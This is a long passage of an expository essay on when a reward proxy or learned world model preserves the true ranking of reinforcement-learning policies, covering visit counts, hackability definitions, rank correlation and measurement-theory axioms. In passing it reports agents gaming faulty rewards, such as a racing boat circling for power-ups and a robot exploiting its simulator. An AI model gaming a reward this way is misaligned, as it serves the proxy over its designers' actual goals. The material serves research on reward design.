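# When a proxy preserves the ranking of options and when no proxy can

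## Policies, values and proxies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical score, the reward. Designers can seldom write down a score that captures everything they want, so they train the agent on a stand-in, or proxy. The proxy ranks the agent's possible behaviours from worst to best, and training moves the agent up that ranking. The designers' actual goal also ranks these behaviours. Whether the two rankings agree is a mathematical question, much of which has an exact answer.

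The best-known proxies are reward functions. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a boat trained to play a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers language models that learn from an automatic answer-checker. It treats the checker's acceptance rate as the proxy and the rate of correct answers as the true value. The checker accepts some wrong answers, and the reward depends only on the total share accepted. If wrong but accepted answers replace an equal share of correct ones, the reward does not change.

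A proxy can also replace real-world tests. Testing robots on hardware is slow, so engineers train a model that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each movement, and run the robot's control program inside the prediction. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists preserving the real-world ranking of control programs among the aims of such testing. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports a video model that ranked eight control programs accurately even though its predicted success rates were too low. That error doesn't matter for choosing the best of the eight, but it does for deciding whether the best is good enough to use.

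The ranking does not always survive. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two learned models on eight robot programs whose success rates run from 29.3% to 85.0%. One model put all eight in the right order, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. The other had an average error of 8.3 points, put several programs in the wrong order, and underrated the three strongest by 12 to 18 points. (The "truth" in this test was itself a conventional simulator.)

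In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy. Nobody can predict which behaviours a training run will pass through, so they ask the stricter question of whether switching from one behaviour to another can ever increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. Answering this requires a precise definition of a behaviour and of how a reward function scores it.

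### The decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the process is in one of finitely many states, and the agent takes one of finitely many actions. The transition probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means here. A starting distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state. The reward function R assigns a number R(s,a) to taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward received t steps after the start is multiplied by γᵗ.

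Some versions let the reward depend on the next state as well. If the transition probabilities are fixed, averaging this reward over the possible next states gives a function R(s,a) with the same expected totals. This simplification can fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain, because the average depends on them.

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so with |S| states and |A| actions there are finitely many, |A| to the power |S|. A randomised stationary policy gives each action in each state a probability that is the same at every time step. Deterministic policies are the special case where every probability is 0 or 1. A non-stationary policy may depend on more than the current state. Skalse and colleagues let it depend on everything that has happened so far, while *Imperfect World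 Models are Exploitable* (2026), a study of learned world models, lets it depend only on the current state and the time step.

The value of a policy π is the total discounted reward that it earns on average:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over the randomness in the starting state, the transitions and the policy. The options are policies, ranked by J. This ranking is the true one when J is computed with the reward and transitions that really matter.

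### Visit counts

The formula for J mixes together what the agent does and how much each thing is worth. Visit counts pull them apart. For a policy π, let

F(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

This is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. It does not depend on the reward function. At each step the probabilities of all the state-action pairs add up to 1, so the discounted counts add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) for every policy.

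To get from the counts to the value takes three moves, which Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, write out line by line. The average of a discounted sum is the discounted sum of the averages; rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, so the infinite sum causes no trouble. The average reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs (s,a), of R(s,a) times the probability of that pair at step t. Now change the order of summation and collect everything that multiplies R(s,a). What collects there is exactly F(s,a), and so

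J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F(s,a), summed over all pairs (s,a).

In the language of vectors, J is the inner product of R and F: line up the two lists of numbers, multiply entry by entry, and add. (Milosevic and Scherf multiply their counts by 1−γ so that they sum to 1. Every value shrinks by the same factor and no ranking changes.)

Value is therefore linear in the visit counts, though not in the action probabilities. If one policy's counts lie halfway between those of two others, its value lies halfway between theirs under every reward function. Most of the theory of reward proxies depends on this linearity.

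### A two-state example

Skalse and colleagues use a process with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. Action a leads to state a from either state. The process starts in each state with probability one half. The discount factor is 0.5, so the visit counts of every policy sum to 2.

Each of the four deterministic policies πᵢⱼ takes action i in state 0 and action j in state 1. The policy π₀₀ always moves to state 0. Half the time it starts in state 1 and takes action 0 there once, at step 0, which contributes 0.5 to F(1,0). The other half of the time it starts in state 0, which contributes 0.5 to F(0,0). From step 1 on it is always in state 0, which adds 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, so F(0,0) is 1.5. F is calculated the same way for the other policies.

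Skalse and colleagues do not specify the reward. Suppose that the true reward is R(0,0) = 0 for staying in state 0, R(0,1) = 4 for moving from state 0 to state 1, and R(1,0) = R(1,1) = 1 for either action in state 1.

| Policy | Behaviour | F(0,0) | F(0,1) | F(1,0) | F(1,1) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀₀ | always goes to state 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| π₀₁ | stays where it starts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
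| π₁₁ | always goes to state 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| π₁₀ | switches at every step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The value of π₁₁, for instance, is 0.5 × 4 + 1.5 × 1 = 3.5. Under the best policy, the agent keeps returning to state 0 so that it can leave again.

We can combine π₀₀ and π₁₁ by tossing a fair coin at the start and following the chosen policy throughout. This mixture has visit counts equal to the average of the two rows, (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75), and value 2, halfway between 0.5 and 3.5. We can instead average the action probabilities, which means tossing a new coin at every step. That policy has counts (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and value 3, because it makes the high-reward move from 0 to 1 more often. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hallway, where choosing left or right once and walking on is a different behaviour from choosing again at each step.

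### The region that visit counts fill

Each row of the table is a point in a space with four coordinates, one for each state-action pair. Every randomised policy also gives a point. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) states that, in general, these points fill the convex hull of the deterministic policies' points, which is the set of all weighted averages of those finitely many points. The hull lies in a flat space of |S|(|A|−1) dimensions. For two states and two actions, it is part of a plane, even though each point has four coordinates.

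The missing dimensions come from bookkeeping. An agent can only act in a state if it started there or arrived there, so the counts for a state must equal the chance of starting in it plus γ times the counts of whatever leads into it. For state 0 of the example:

F(0,0) + F(0,1) = 0.5 + 0.5 · [ F(0,0) + F(1,0) ]

State 1 has an equation of the same form. Milosevic and Scherf show that these flow equations, one per state, describe the region completely when combined with the condition that no count is negative. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) credits the idea to a linear programme that Manne published in 1960 for a version of the problem without discounting.

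In the example, two of the counts determine the rest. Let x be F(0,1) and y be F(1,0), the discounted numbers of switches in each direction. The flow equations then give F(0,0) = 1 − 2x + y and F(1,1) = 1 + x − 2y. Since neither may be negative, the possible pairs (x,y) fill a kite with corners at (0,0), (0.5,0), (1,1) and (0,0.5), which are π₀₁, π₁₁, π₁₀ and π₀₀. Substituting into the value gives

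J = 1 + 5x − y

Policies of equal value lie on parallel straight lines across the kite. As a line slides from one side of the kite to the other, it meets the policies in their true ordering and reaches the best policy, (1,1), last.

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners belong to the deterministic policies in any finite process, as they do in this example. Suppose the counts of a deterministic policy were a weighted average of two other points. Because counts cannot be negative, the policies behind those two points could never take an action that the deterministic policy avoids. They would then do exactly what it does in every state they visit, so their points would be the same as its own. This contradicts the assumption that they were other points, so the deterministic policy's point must be a corner. Conversely, every corner is the unique best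 point for some reward function, and every reward function has a deterministic policy among its best, so every corner must belong to a deterministic policy.

We can also recover a policy from a point. Dividing F(s,a) by the total count for state s gives the probability of taking action a there. (If the policy never visits a state, its actions there don't affect the counts, so any choice works.) For the coin-toss mixture of π₀₀ and π₁₁, this gives a policy that stays where it is with probability 0.75 at each step and switches otherwise. This policy has no memory, but it has the same visit counts as the mixture and hence the same value under every reward function. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) restates the general theorem, due to Feinberg and Rothblum, that for any policy, including one that uses the past, this division yields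 a stationary policy with the same counts. Allowing memory therefore adds no new points to the region.

### Replacing the reward or the dynamics

Value depends on two things, R and F, and a proxy can get either wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines an environment as a decision process without its reward function, and a task as a decision process without its transition probabilities. A reward proxy replaces R in the same environment, while a dynamics model, or world model, replaces the transition probabilities in the same task, which changes F.

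Suppose the designer of the two-state process overlooks only the reward of 4 for moving from state 0 to state 1. The proxy reward is then 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. The kite is unchanged, but the value becomes 1 + x − y, so the parallel lines cross the kite at a different angle. The proxy values of π₀₀, π₀₁, π₁₁ and π₁₀ are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 1. The proxy's best policy is therefore π₁₁, which goes to state 1 and stays there. But switching from π₁₀ to π₁₁ lowers the true value from 5 to 3.5, even though it raises the proxy value from 1 to 1.5.

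A proxy can also have the true reward but the wrong dynamics. For example, a learned model might treat state 1 as a trap that neither action can leave. In this model π₁₀ makes its high-reward move at most once, and its visit counts become (0, 0.5, 1.5, 0). The counts of π₀₀ change to (1, 0, 1, 0). The four values, in the same order as before, are 1, 1, 3.5 and 3.5. The kite has changed shape, and in general value is not linear in the transition probabilities, because errors in them compound from step to step. The trap model wrongly ties π₀₀ with π₀₁ and π₁₁ with π₁₀, but unlike the faulty reward it does not reverse the order of any pair among these four policies.

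## Kinds of agreement between a proxy and the truth

A proxy can wrongly rank two policies as equal, as the trap model does, or reverse their order, as the faulty reward does. So "the proxy agrees with the truth" can mean several things, some of which do not imply the others.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the differences with a household robot that can clean any combination of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A policy is a set of rooms to clean, so there are eight policies, from cleaning nothing to cleaning everything. Each room has a reward of at least zero, and a policy's value is the total reward of the rooms it cleans. If the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are (1, 2, 3), cleaning the attic and the kitchen has value 4.

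### From equal values to no reversals

The strictest kind of agreement requires the proxy to give every policy its true value, but choosing between policies requires less. If each room is worth 1 and the proxy assigns it 2, every policy's value doubles and the ranking stays the same. Two reward functions are *equivalent* on a policy set if they rank its policies identically, including ties. Equivalent rewards need not be proportional. For example, true rewards of (1, 1.5, 2) and proxy rewards of (3, 4, 5) put the eight policies in the same order.

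Nearly equal rewards, however, can produce opposite rankings. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a tiny multiple of a reward function is very close to its own negative. For example, changing the reward for each room cleaned from 0.01 to −0.01 moves cleaning every room from first to last in the ranking.

A *simplification* loses some distinctions and changes nothing else. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ on a policy set if, for all policies π and π′ in the set,

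- J₁(π) < J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′), and
- J₁(π) = J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) = J₂(π′),

and if R₂ also ties at least one pair that R₁ does not. R₁ is then a *refinement* of R₂. Take true rewards of (1, 1.5, 2) and a proxy of (1, 1, 1), which just counts rooms. The eight true values are all different. The proxy ties the three single rooms with one another, and likewise the three pairs of rooms. It reverses nothing, because even the worst pair (2.5) is truly better than the best single room (2).

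The weakest of these conditions only forbids reversals. Two reward functions are *hackable* on a policy set if it contains policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Otherwise they are *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may break true ties as well as create new ones. Suppose each room is truly worth 1 and the proxy is (1, 1, 0), which leaves out the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen are truly equal, but the proxy gives them 1 and 0, so the proxy is not a simplification. It is still unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen shifts the comparison between two policies by at most 1 and any true difference is at least 1. The proxy can therefore turn a true difference into a tie but cannot reverse it.

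A reward function is *trivial* on a policy set if it gives every policy there the same value. It never ranks one policy above another, so it cannot reverse the order of any pair. This makes it unhackable with respect to every other reward function, but also useless as a proxy.

All these definitions also apply to dynamics models, with *unexploitable* replacing *unhackable*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* argues that a safe model must preserve order across the whole policy set, and its three-state example shows why a partial check can mislead. Every policy in the example takes a certain action with the same probability θ in all states, and the true value rises with θ. Under one of the wrong models, value falls until θ reaches about 0.3 and then rises, so comparing only policies with θ above 0.3 would not reveal the error.

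### When leaving out detail is safe

The proxy (1, 1, 0) is safe when every room's true reward is 1, but (1, 0, 0) is not. It ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, 1 against 0, when the true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that treats unequal rooms as equal can also be safe or unsafe. The proxy (1, 1, 1) is safe for true rewards of (1, 1.5, 2), but not for (1, 1.5, 3). With the second set of rewards, the kitchen alone is worth 3 and the attic and bedroom together are worth only 2.5, while the proxy gives them 1 and 2. If the other two rewards stay fixed, the proxy is unsafe when the kitchen's true reward exceeds 2.5.

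For any number of rooms, Skalse and colleagues prove that the proxy is hackable exactly when there are two sets of rooms, S₁ and S₂, such that

Σ true rewards in S₁ > Σ true rewards in S₂, and
Σ proxy rewards in S₁ < Σ proxy rewards in S₂.

This mostly restates the definition in terms of rooms, but it reduces the number of comparisons to check. A room in both sets adds the same amount to both sides, so we only need to compare sets with no room in common. We can also skip comparisons with the empty set, which never reverse because no reward is negative. With three rooms, six comparisons remain: each room against each other room, and each room against the remaining two. With ten rooms, 28,501 remain.

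If a proxy keeps the true rewards of some rooms and sets the rest to zero, the omission is safe only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than the smallest positive difference between two sets of kept rooms. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that omissions are fine if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing kept, but this can fail when the kept rooms differ in value. Suppose the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are (1, 1.5, 0.7) and the proxy is (1, 1.5, 0). The omitted kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms, but more than the 0.5 difference between them. The attic and kitchen together are truly worth 1.7, more than the bedroom's 1.5, yet the proxy ranks the bedroom higher, 1.5 to 1. Skalse and colleagues note in their appendix that there is no obvious simple rule for safe omissions, and that one has to compare the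 sets.

### Best policies and rank correlation

Another common standard concerns only the top of the ranking. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified if its best policy has a lower true value than the truly best policy. Equivalent rewards always have the same best policies, but unhackable rewards may not. For example, under (1, 1, 0), cleaning only the attic and bedroom ties for first place with cleaning everything, although leaving the kitchen dirty lowers the true value from 3 to 2. Whether this proxy counts as misspecified depends on how the robot breaks the tie.

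If a proxy is unhackable and the policy set is finite, at least one truly best policy also has the highest proxy value of any policy. Suppose instead that some policy had a higher proxy value than every truly best policy. The absence of reversals would then make that policy truly best as well, which is a contradiction. The guarantee is less useful when many policies tie for the highest proxy value, and under a trivial proxy all policies tie.

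A proxy can have the same best policy as the true reward and still reverse the order of other policies. With true rewards of (1, 1.5, 3) and the proxy (1, 1, 1), cleaning everything is the only best policy under both, but the reversal described above still occurs among the other policies.

Rank correlation measures agreement by degree. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward function with a person's preferences by means of a statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

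τ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same strict order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the proxy's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the true ranking. The result lies between −1 and 1. The table applies the formula to all 28 pairs of the robot's policies, with the true reward in place of a person.

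| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Relation | Reversals | Same best policies? | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | equivalent | 0 | yes | 1.00 |
| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | simplification | 0 | yes | 0.89 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | unhackable only | 0 | no | 0.76 |
| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | hackable | 1 | yes | 0.81 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | hackable | 1 | no | 0.53 |

The hackable proxy in the fourth row has a higher correlation than the unhackable one in the third because ties lower τ, as reversals do. Ties alone can make τ very low. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among 100 actions of different true value, and the proxy gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest. The proxy ranks the best of the 100 deterministic policies first and never reverses the true order of any two, but τ is only 0.14.

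A score of exactly 1 means equivalence, but only on the pairs used to compute it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes these as the finitely many pairs for which someone has collected human preferences. A high score below 1 still allows some pairs to be reversed. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns rewards from preference feedback, reports average correlations over policies of 0.94, 0.36 and 0.91 in three comparisons. If no policies tie, 0.94 means the learned reward reverses about 3% of pairs. The score does not show which pairs those are or how much true value they involve.

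### Symmetric but not transitive

If R₁ is unhackable with respect to R₂, then R₂ is unhackable with respect to R₁, since swapping the two policies turns one condition into the other. This symmetry is odd, because training raises the proxy, while people care about the truth. Skalse and colleagues considered looking only at sequences of policies along which the proxy value rises. This restriction changes nothing, because if the proxy and the truth rank two policies in opposite orders, moving from the policy with the lower proxy value to the one with the higher is already such a sequence.

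Unhackability is not transitive, however. The constant reward (0, 0, 0) is unhackable with respect to both (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), which are hackable with respect to each other. The same failure occurs with nontrivial rewards. The proxy (1, 1, 0) has no reversals with either (1, 1, 1) or (3, 1, 1), but (3, 1, 1) ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together, and (1, 1, 1) does the opposite. A designer who replaces a safe proxy with one that never contradicts it therefore cannot assume that the new proxy is safe.

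A simplification of a simplification is also a simplification of the original reward. Two simplifications of the same reward are unhackable with respect to each other, because every strict preference in either one is also in the original. Two refinements of the same reward, however, can conflict, because each may break the reward's ties in a different direction.

### Why every pair counts

Skalse and colleagues compare every pair of policies because the path of training is unpredictable. Checking only the proxy's best policy would be enough if training always found it, but training methods are poorly understood and their results vary from run to run. The paper cites a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and did so much better than earlier versions that it broke the simulator. Comparing every pair covers such jumps. If the final policy has a strictly higher proxy value than the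 initial one, an unhackable proxy guarantees that the final policy's true value is no lower, whatever happened in between.

Muslimani and colleagues look beyond the optimum for a different reason. An agent that learns while in use spends much of its time following policies that are not yet optimal, and its performance during that period also matters.

The usual objection is that the definition rejects a proxy for a single harmless reversal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the definition "clearly too restrictive" and judge a proxy instead by its correlation with the true reward under ordinary behaviour. They also want a threshold, so that a mediocre result does not count as reward hacking just because a better one was possible. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that hackability does not reveal whether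 the resulting policy does good or harm. They count a policy as harmful if it does worse than not deploying the agent. By that standard, the cleaning robot cannot do harm. Even if it cleans only the attic under the hackable proxy (1, 0, 0), that is one more clean room than there would be without it.

A proxy that reverses the order of two outputs can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient training, which shifts probability towards outputs that score above the current average. If a mediocre output is much likelier at the start than the best one, training can shift probability to the mediocre output and stall for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that scores the mediocre output too low, perhaps even below a bad one, prevents this stall. The proof covers a simplified setting with a single prompt and exact gradients. In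 experiments with language models, measures of ranking accuracy that weight errors by their expected harm usually predicted the outcome of training better than plain accuracy did, though their predictions were sometimes still weak.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". An elaborate behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward creates a reversal, but training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. Their example is a dishwashing agent that happens to solve climate change. A simple behaviour of the same kind is more worrying because training may find it early, leading people to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true reward.

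One way to relax the definition is to ignore reversals that lose little true value. Another is to consider fewer policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who correct a hand-written reward using preference comparisons, prove unhackability for just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the corrected reward. Their proof assumes error-free preferences and applies once that best policy has stopped changing. Skalse and colleagues suggest a third option, weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. This requires assumptions about the path of training, which the strict definition was designed to avoid.

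## What a ranking says about the numbers that represent it

The cleaning robot's eight policies rank in the same order whether the rewards are (1, 1.5, 2) or (3, 4, 5), so the ranking alone isn't enough to identify the rewards. Measurement theory studies how much a ranking reveals about the numbers behind it. A ranking of separate options fixes only the order of their values. If the ranking also covers mixtures of those options, and a mixture's value is the average of its parts' values, it fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between values too.

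The theory owes much to a dispute about psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee whether human sensation can be measured. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, recounts that the committee debated for seven years and disagreed mainly about what "measurement" means. Its test case was a scale of loudness built from listeners' judgements of how many times louder one tone is than another. Stevens, a psychologist who had worked on that scale, proposed defining measurement as assigning numerals to things by any consistent rule. Under this definition, kinds of measurement differ in which changes we can make to the numerals without making them less useful. For example, we can convert lengths from feet to inches, but if we square them, they no longer add up when we lay two rods end to end.

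### Representation and uniqueness

Suppes and Zinnes (1963) made this idea exact in *Basic Measurement Theory*. They start from a relational system, which is a set of things with one or more relations among them, such as a set of weights and the relation "is less heavy than". For the robot, the things are the eight policies and the relation is "is worse than". A *representation theorem* gives conditions under which we can assign each thing a number so that one thing stands in the relation to another exactly when its number is smaller. (Other systems may need a different relation between numbers.) A *uniqueness theorem* describes how any two such assignments can differ. Narens and Luce (1986) give the classic case of extensive quantities, such as length. Any two measures of the same quantity differ only by a constant factor, so choosing a unit fixes all the numbers.

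This approach is known as the representational theory of measurement, and its standard treatise is *Foundations of Measurement* by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971). *From Utility Measurement to the Representational Theory of Measurement* traces the theory to Patrick Suppes's research at Stanford between 1953 and 1957 on utility, the numerical representation of preferences. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes applying it to AI systems, ordered by the relation "is at least as capable as".

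The uniqueness theorem determines the type of scale. Stevens distinguished four:

| Scale | Allowed changes to the numbers | Example | A statement that the scale supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| nominal | any one-to-one replacement | numbers on football shirts | A and B are different |
| ordinal | any strictly increasing function | hardness of minerals | A is above B |
| interval | any positive affine transformation | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | the gap from A to B is twice the gap from C to D |
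| ratio | multiplication by a positive constant | length, mass | A is twice B |

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement *meaningful* if the allowed changes of scale never alter whether it is true. Suppose the temperature reached 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and 110 today. Today's figure is 1.10 times yesterday's, but in Celsius the figures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. The statement that today was 1.10 times as hot is therefore meaningless. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. If the temperature reaches 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit on three days, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

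An arithmetical operation can be meaningful in one statement and meaningless in another, even on the same scale. On an interval scale, it is meaningless to say that the temperatures of two days add up to more than the temperature of a third. But it is meaningful to say that January was warmer on average than February, because a change of zero point shifts both averages equally. On an ordinal scale, even a comparison of averages can be meaningless. Stevens noted that psychologists often average ordinal scores anyway. He tolerated this because it often led to useful results, but he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. The same warning applies to proxies, because the value of a policy is an average over chance events.

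Suppes and Zinnes point out that the scale type of a list of numbers depends on which relations the numbers represent. The values 0.5, 1, 3.5 and 5 of the four deterministic policies in the two-state process are ordinal if we know only how those four policies rank. They are more than ordinal if we also know how mixtures of the policies rank and require each mixture's number to be the weighted average of its policies' numbers.

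### What an ordering alone determines

An ordering is *complete* if it ranks every pair of options, possibly as equal. It is *transitive* if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. For finitely many options, these two properties guarantee a numerical representation. One such representation assigns each option the number of options that are strictly worse than it. If A is worse than B, then A and everything worse than A are worse than B, so B gets a higher number. Tied options get equal numbers.

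The guarantee extends to any countable set, meaning one whose members we can write in a list, even an endless one. Suppes and Zinnes go down the list and place one option at a time. The first option gets 0. If the nth option is better than all the earlier ones, it gets n, and if it is worse than all of them, it gets −n. Otherwise it falls between two options that already have numbers, and it gets a fraction between those numbers. There is always room, because between any two fractions lies another. (Tied options share a number.)

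Randomised policies are too numerous to list, and for them the guarantee fails. Suppose a designer of the two-state process wants as many switches from state 0 to state 1 as possible, and counts the switches back only to break ties. In the coordinates of the kite, the designer ranks policies by x first and then by y. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. It is complete and transitive, and it ranks the four deterministic policies, from worst to best, as π₀₁, π₀₀, π₁₁, π₁₀. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 represent that ranking, but no assignment of numbers represents the ordering of all the randomised policies.

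To see why, suppose some assignment u did. For each x from 0 up to but not including 1, the kite contains a vertical line segment of policies. The top of the segment is better than the bottom, so u gives it a higher number, and we can pick a fraction between the two numbers. Every policy on a segment at a larger x is better than every policy on a segment at a smaller x, so the fraction for the larger x must be higher. Every x would therefore have a different fraction. But we can list all the fractions and not all the real numbers between 0 and 1, so there are too few fractions, and u cannot exist.

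Suppes and Zinnes use the same ordering on the whole plane as their example of an ordering with no numerical representation. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves that a complete and transitive ordering has a numerical representation exactly when, after we group tied options together, some countable set of groups is order-dense. A set is order-dense if, whenever group A is worse than group B and neither belongs to the set, some member of the set lies strictly between them. The fractions are such a set among the real numbers.

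The economist Gerard Debreu proved a more convenient test in the 1950s. When the options are points in a finite-dimensional space, numbers can represent any continuous ranking of them. A ranking is continuous if a small enough change to either of two options never overturns a strict preference between them. The lexicographic ordering is not continuous, because it ranks π₀₀ above π₀₁, but any increase in x from π₀₁, however small, produces a policy that it ranks above π₀₀.

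When a representation exists, the ordering determines it only up to a strictly increasing function. Suppose that u and v both represent the same ordering. For each number t that u assigns, pick an option A with u(A) = t and define φ(t) = v(A). Any such A gives the same φ(t), because options with the same u are tied and so have the same v. If s < t, then an option with u equal to s is worse than an option with u equal to t, so φ(s) < φ(t). Hence v = φ(u), and φ is strictly increasing. Conversely, applying a strictly increasing function to u never changes the order.

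The robot's two reward functions both rank cleaning only the kitchen above cleaning only the attic, and cleaning only the attic above cleaning nothing. From worst to best, the values of these options are 0, 1 and 2 under the first function, and 0, 3 and 5 under the second. The differences between consecutive values are equal under the first function (1 and 1) but unequal under the second (3 and 2), so the ranking doesn't determine whether they are equal.

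### What mixtures add

Now suppose the ranking also covers mixtures. Write (1−p)A + pB for the option that carries out B with probability p and A otherwise. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a few axioms about such a ranking are enough to yield numbers with more than ordinal meaning. In Fishburn's version the axioms are:

- *Order.* The ranking is complete and transitive.
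- *Independence.* If A is worse than B, then pA + (1−p)C is worse than pB + (1−p)C, for every option C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity.* If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then some mixture of A and C is worse than B and some mixture of A and C is better than B. Both mixtures give A and C positive probability.

These axioms hold exactly when there is a function u that represents the ranking and satisfies

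u((1−p)A + pB) = (1−p)·u(A) + p·u(B).

A function with this property is *mixture-linear*. If the options are lotteries over prizes, a mixture-linear function gives each lottery its expected utility, which is the average utility of its prizes weighted by probability. The value J is mixture-linear under every reward function because it is linear in the visit counts.

The usual defence of independence uses a coin toss. You choose A or B before the toss, and you get your choice if the coin lands heads and C if it lands tails. If you prefer B to A, it seems reasonable to choose B here too, since your choice makes no difference when the coin lands tails.

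Fishburn tests continuity with a gamble that risks death. You can have $1 for certain, or you can have $2 unless n tosses of a penny all land heads, in which case you are executed. If you would take the $1 no matter how large n is, you violate the axiom. Defenders reply that people accept small risks of death whenever they cross a street. The lexicographic ordering of the kite satisfies the other two axioms but not continuity. π₀₀ is better than π₀₁, but mixing any chance of π₁₀ into π₀₁, however small, makes the mixture better than π₀₀. Fishburn reports a theorem by Hausner that covers such cases. Without continuity, and with independence extended to ties, the ranking can be represented by a list of expected utilities, compared in order of priority.

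Herstein and Milnor gave a more abstract version in 1953. They replaced lotteries with a *mixture set*, any set with a mixing operation that obeys three rules. A mixture that gives A all the weight is A itself. The order of the ingredients does not matter. If we mix A with B and then add more B, the share of A shrinks in proportion. Their independence axiom requires only that if A and B are tied, an even mixture of A and C ties with an even mixture of B and C. Their continuity axiom requires the set of probabilities p for which pA + (1−p)B is at least as good as C to be closed, and likewise the set for which it is at most as good as C. Denti notes in *Expected Utility* (2015) that the weaker independence axiom makes the theorem much harder to prove. The conclusion is the same, and Qin and Shubik (2015) restate it with its uniqueness clause.

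In *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, Mongin (2001) doubts that the extra generality of mixture sets is worth much. Some mixture sets behave very strangely. One has only three members, x, y and z, and mixing x and y with positive weight on both always gives y. In the same way, mixing y and z gives z, and mixing z and x gives x. Mongin recommends either adding axioms that exclude such cases or starting with a convex set, where mixing is ordinary averaging. The visit counts of policies already form a convex set.

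### How ties reveal distances

Denti's proof under the stronger independence axiom also shows how to obtain the numbers. The worst option has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The utility of any other option is the probability p at which the option ties with a mixture that yields the best option with probability p and the worst otherwise.

Fishburn applies this method to the owner of a building firm who must bid for a job. The owner is indifferent between a sure profit of $10,000 and an even chance of losing $10,000 or gaining $100,000. A sure $50,000 ties with an 80% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 20% chance of losing $10,000. If the loss has utility 0 and the largest gain has utility 1, then $10,000 has utility 0.5 and $50,000 has utility 0.8. These utilities are not proportional to money, and we get them entirely from the two ties.

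In the two-state process, π₀₀ is the worst policy, with value 0.5, and π₁₀ is the best, with value 5. Since π₀₁ has value 1, it ties with a mixture that follows π₁₀ with probability 1/9 and π₀₀ otherwise. π₁₁ has value 3.5, so it ties with the mixture that follows π₁₀ with probability 2/3. On the scale from 0 to 1, the four values are therefore 0, 1/9, 2/3 and 1.

The only remaining freedom is the choice of zero and unit. To prove this, suppose that u and v are mixture-linear and represent the same ranking. If all options tie, both functions are constant and differ by a constant. Otherwise choose options A and B with A worse than B, and let

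k = [v(B) − v(A)] / [u(B) − u(A)],

which is positive because both differences are. We need to show that v(C) = v(A) + k·[u(C) − u(A)] for every option C.

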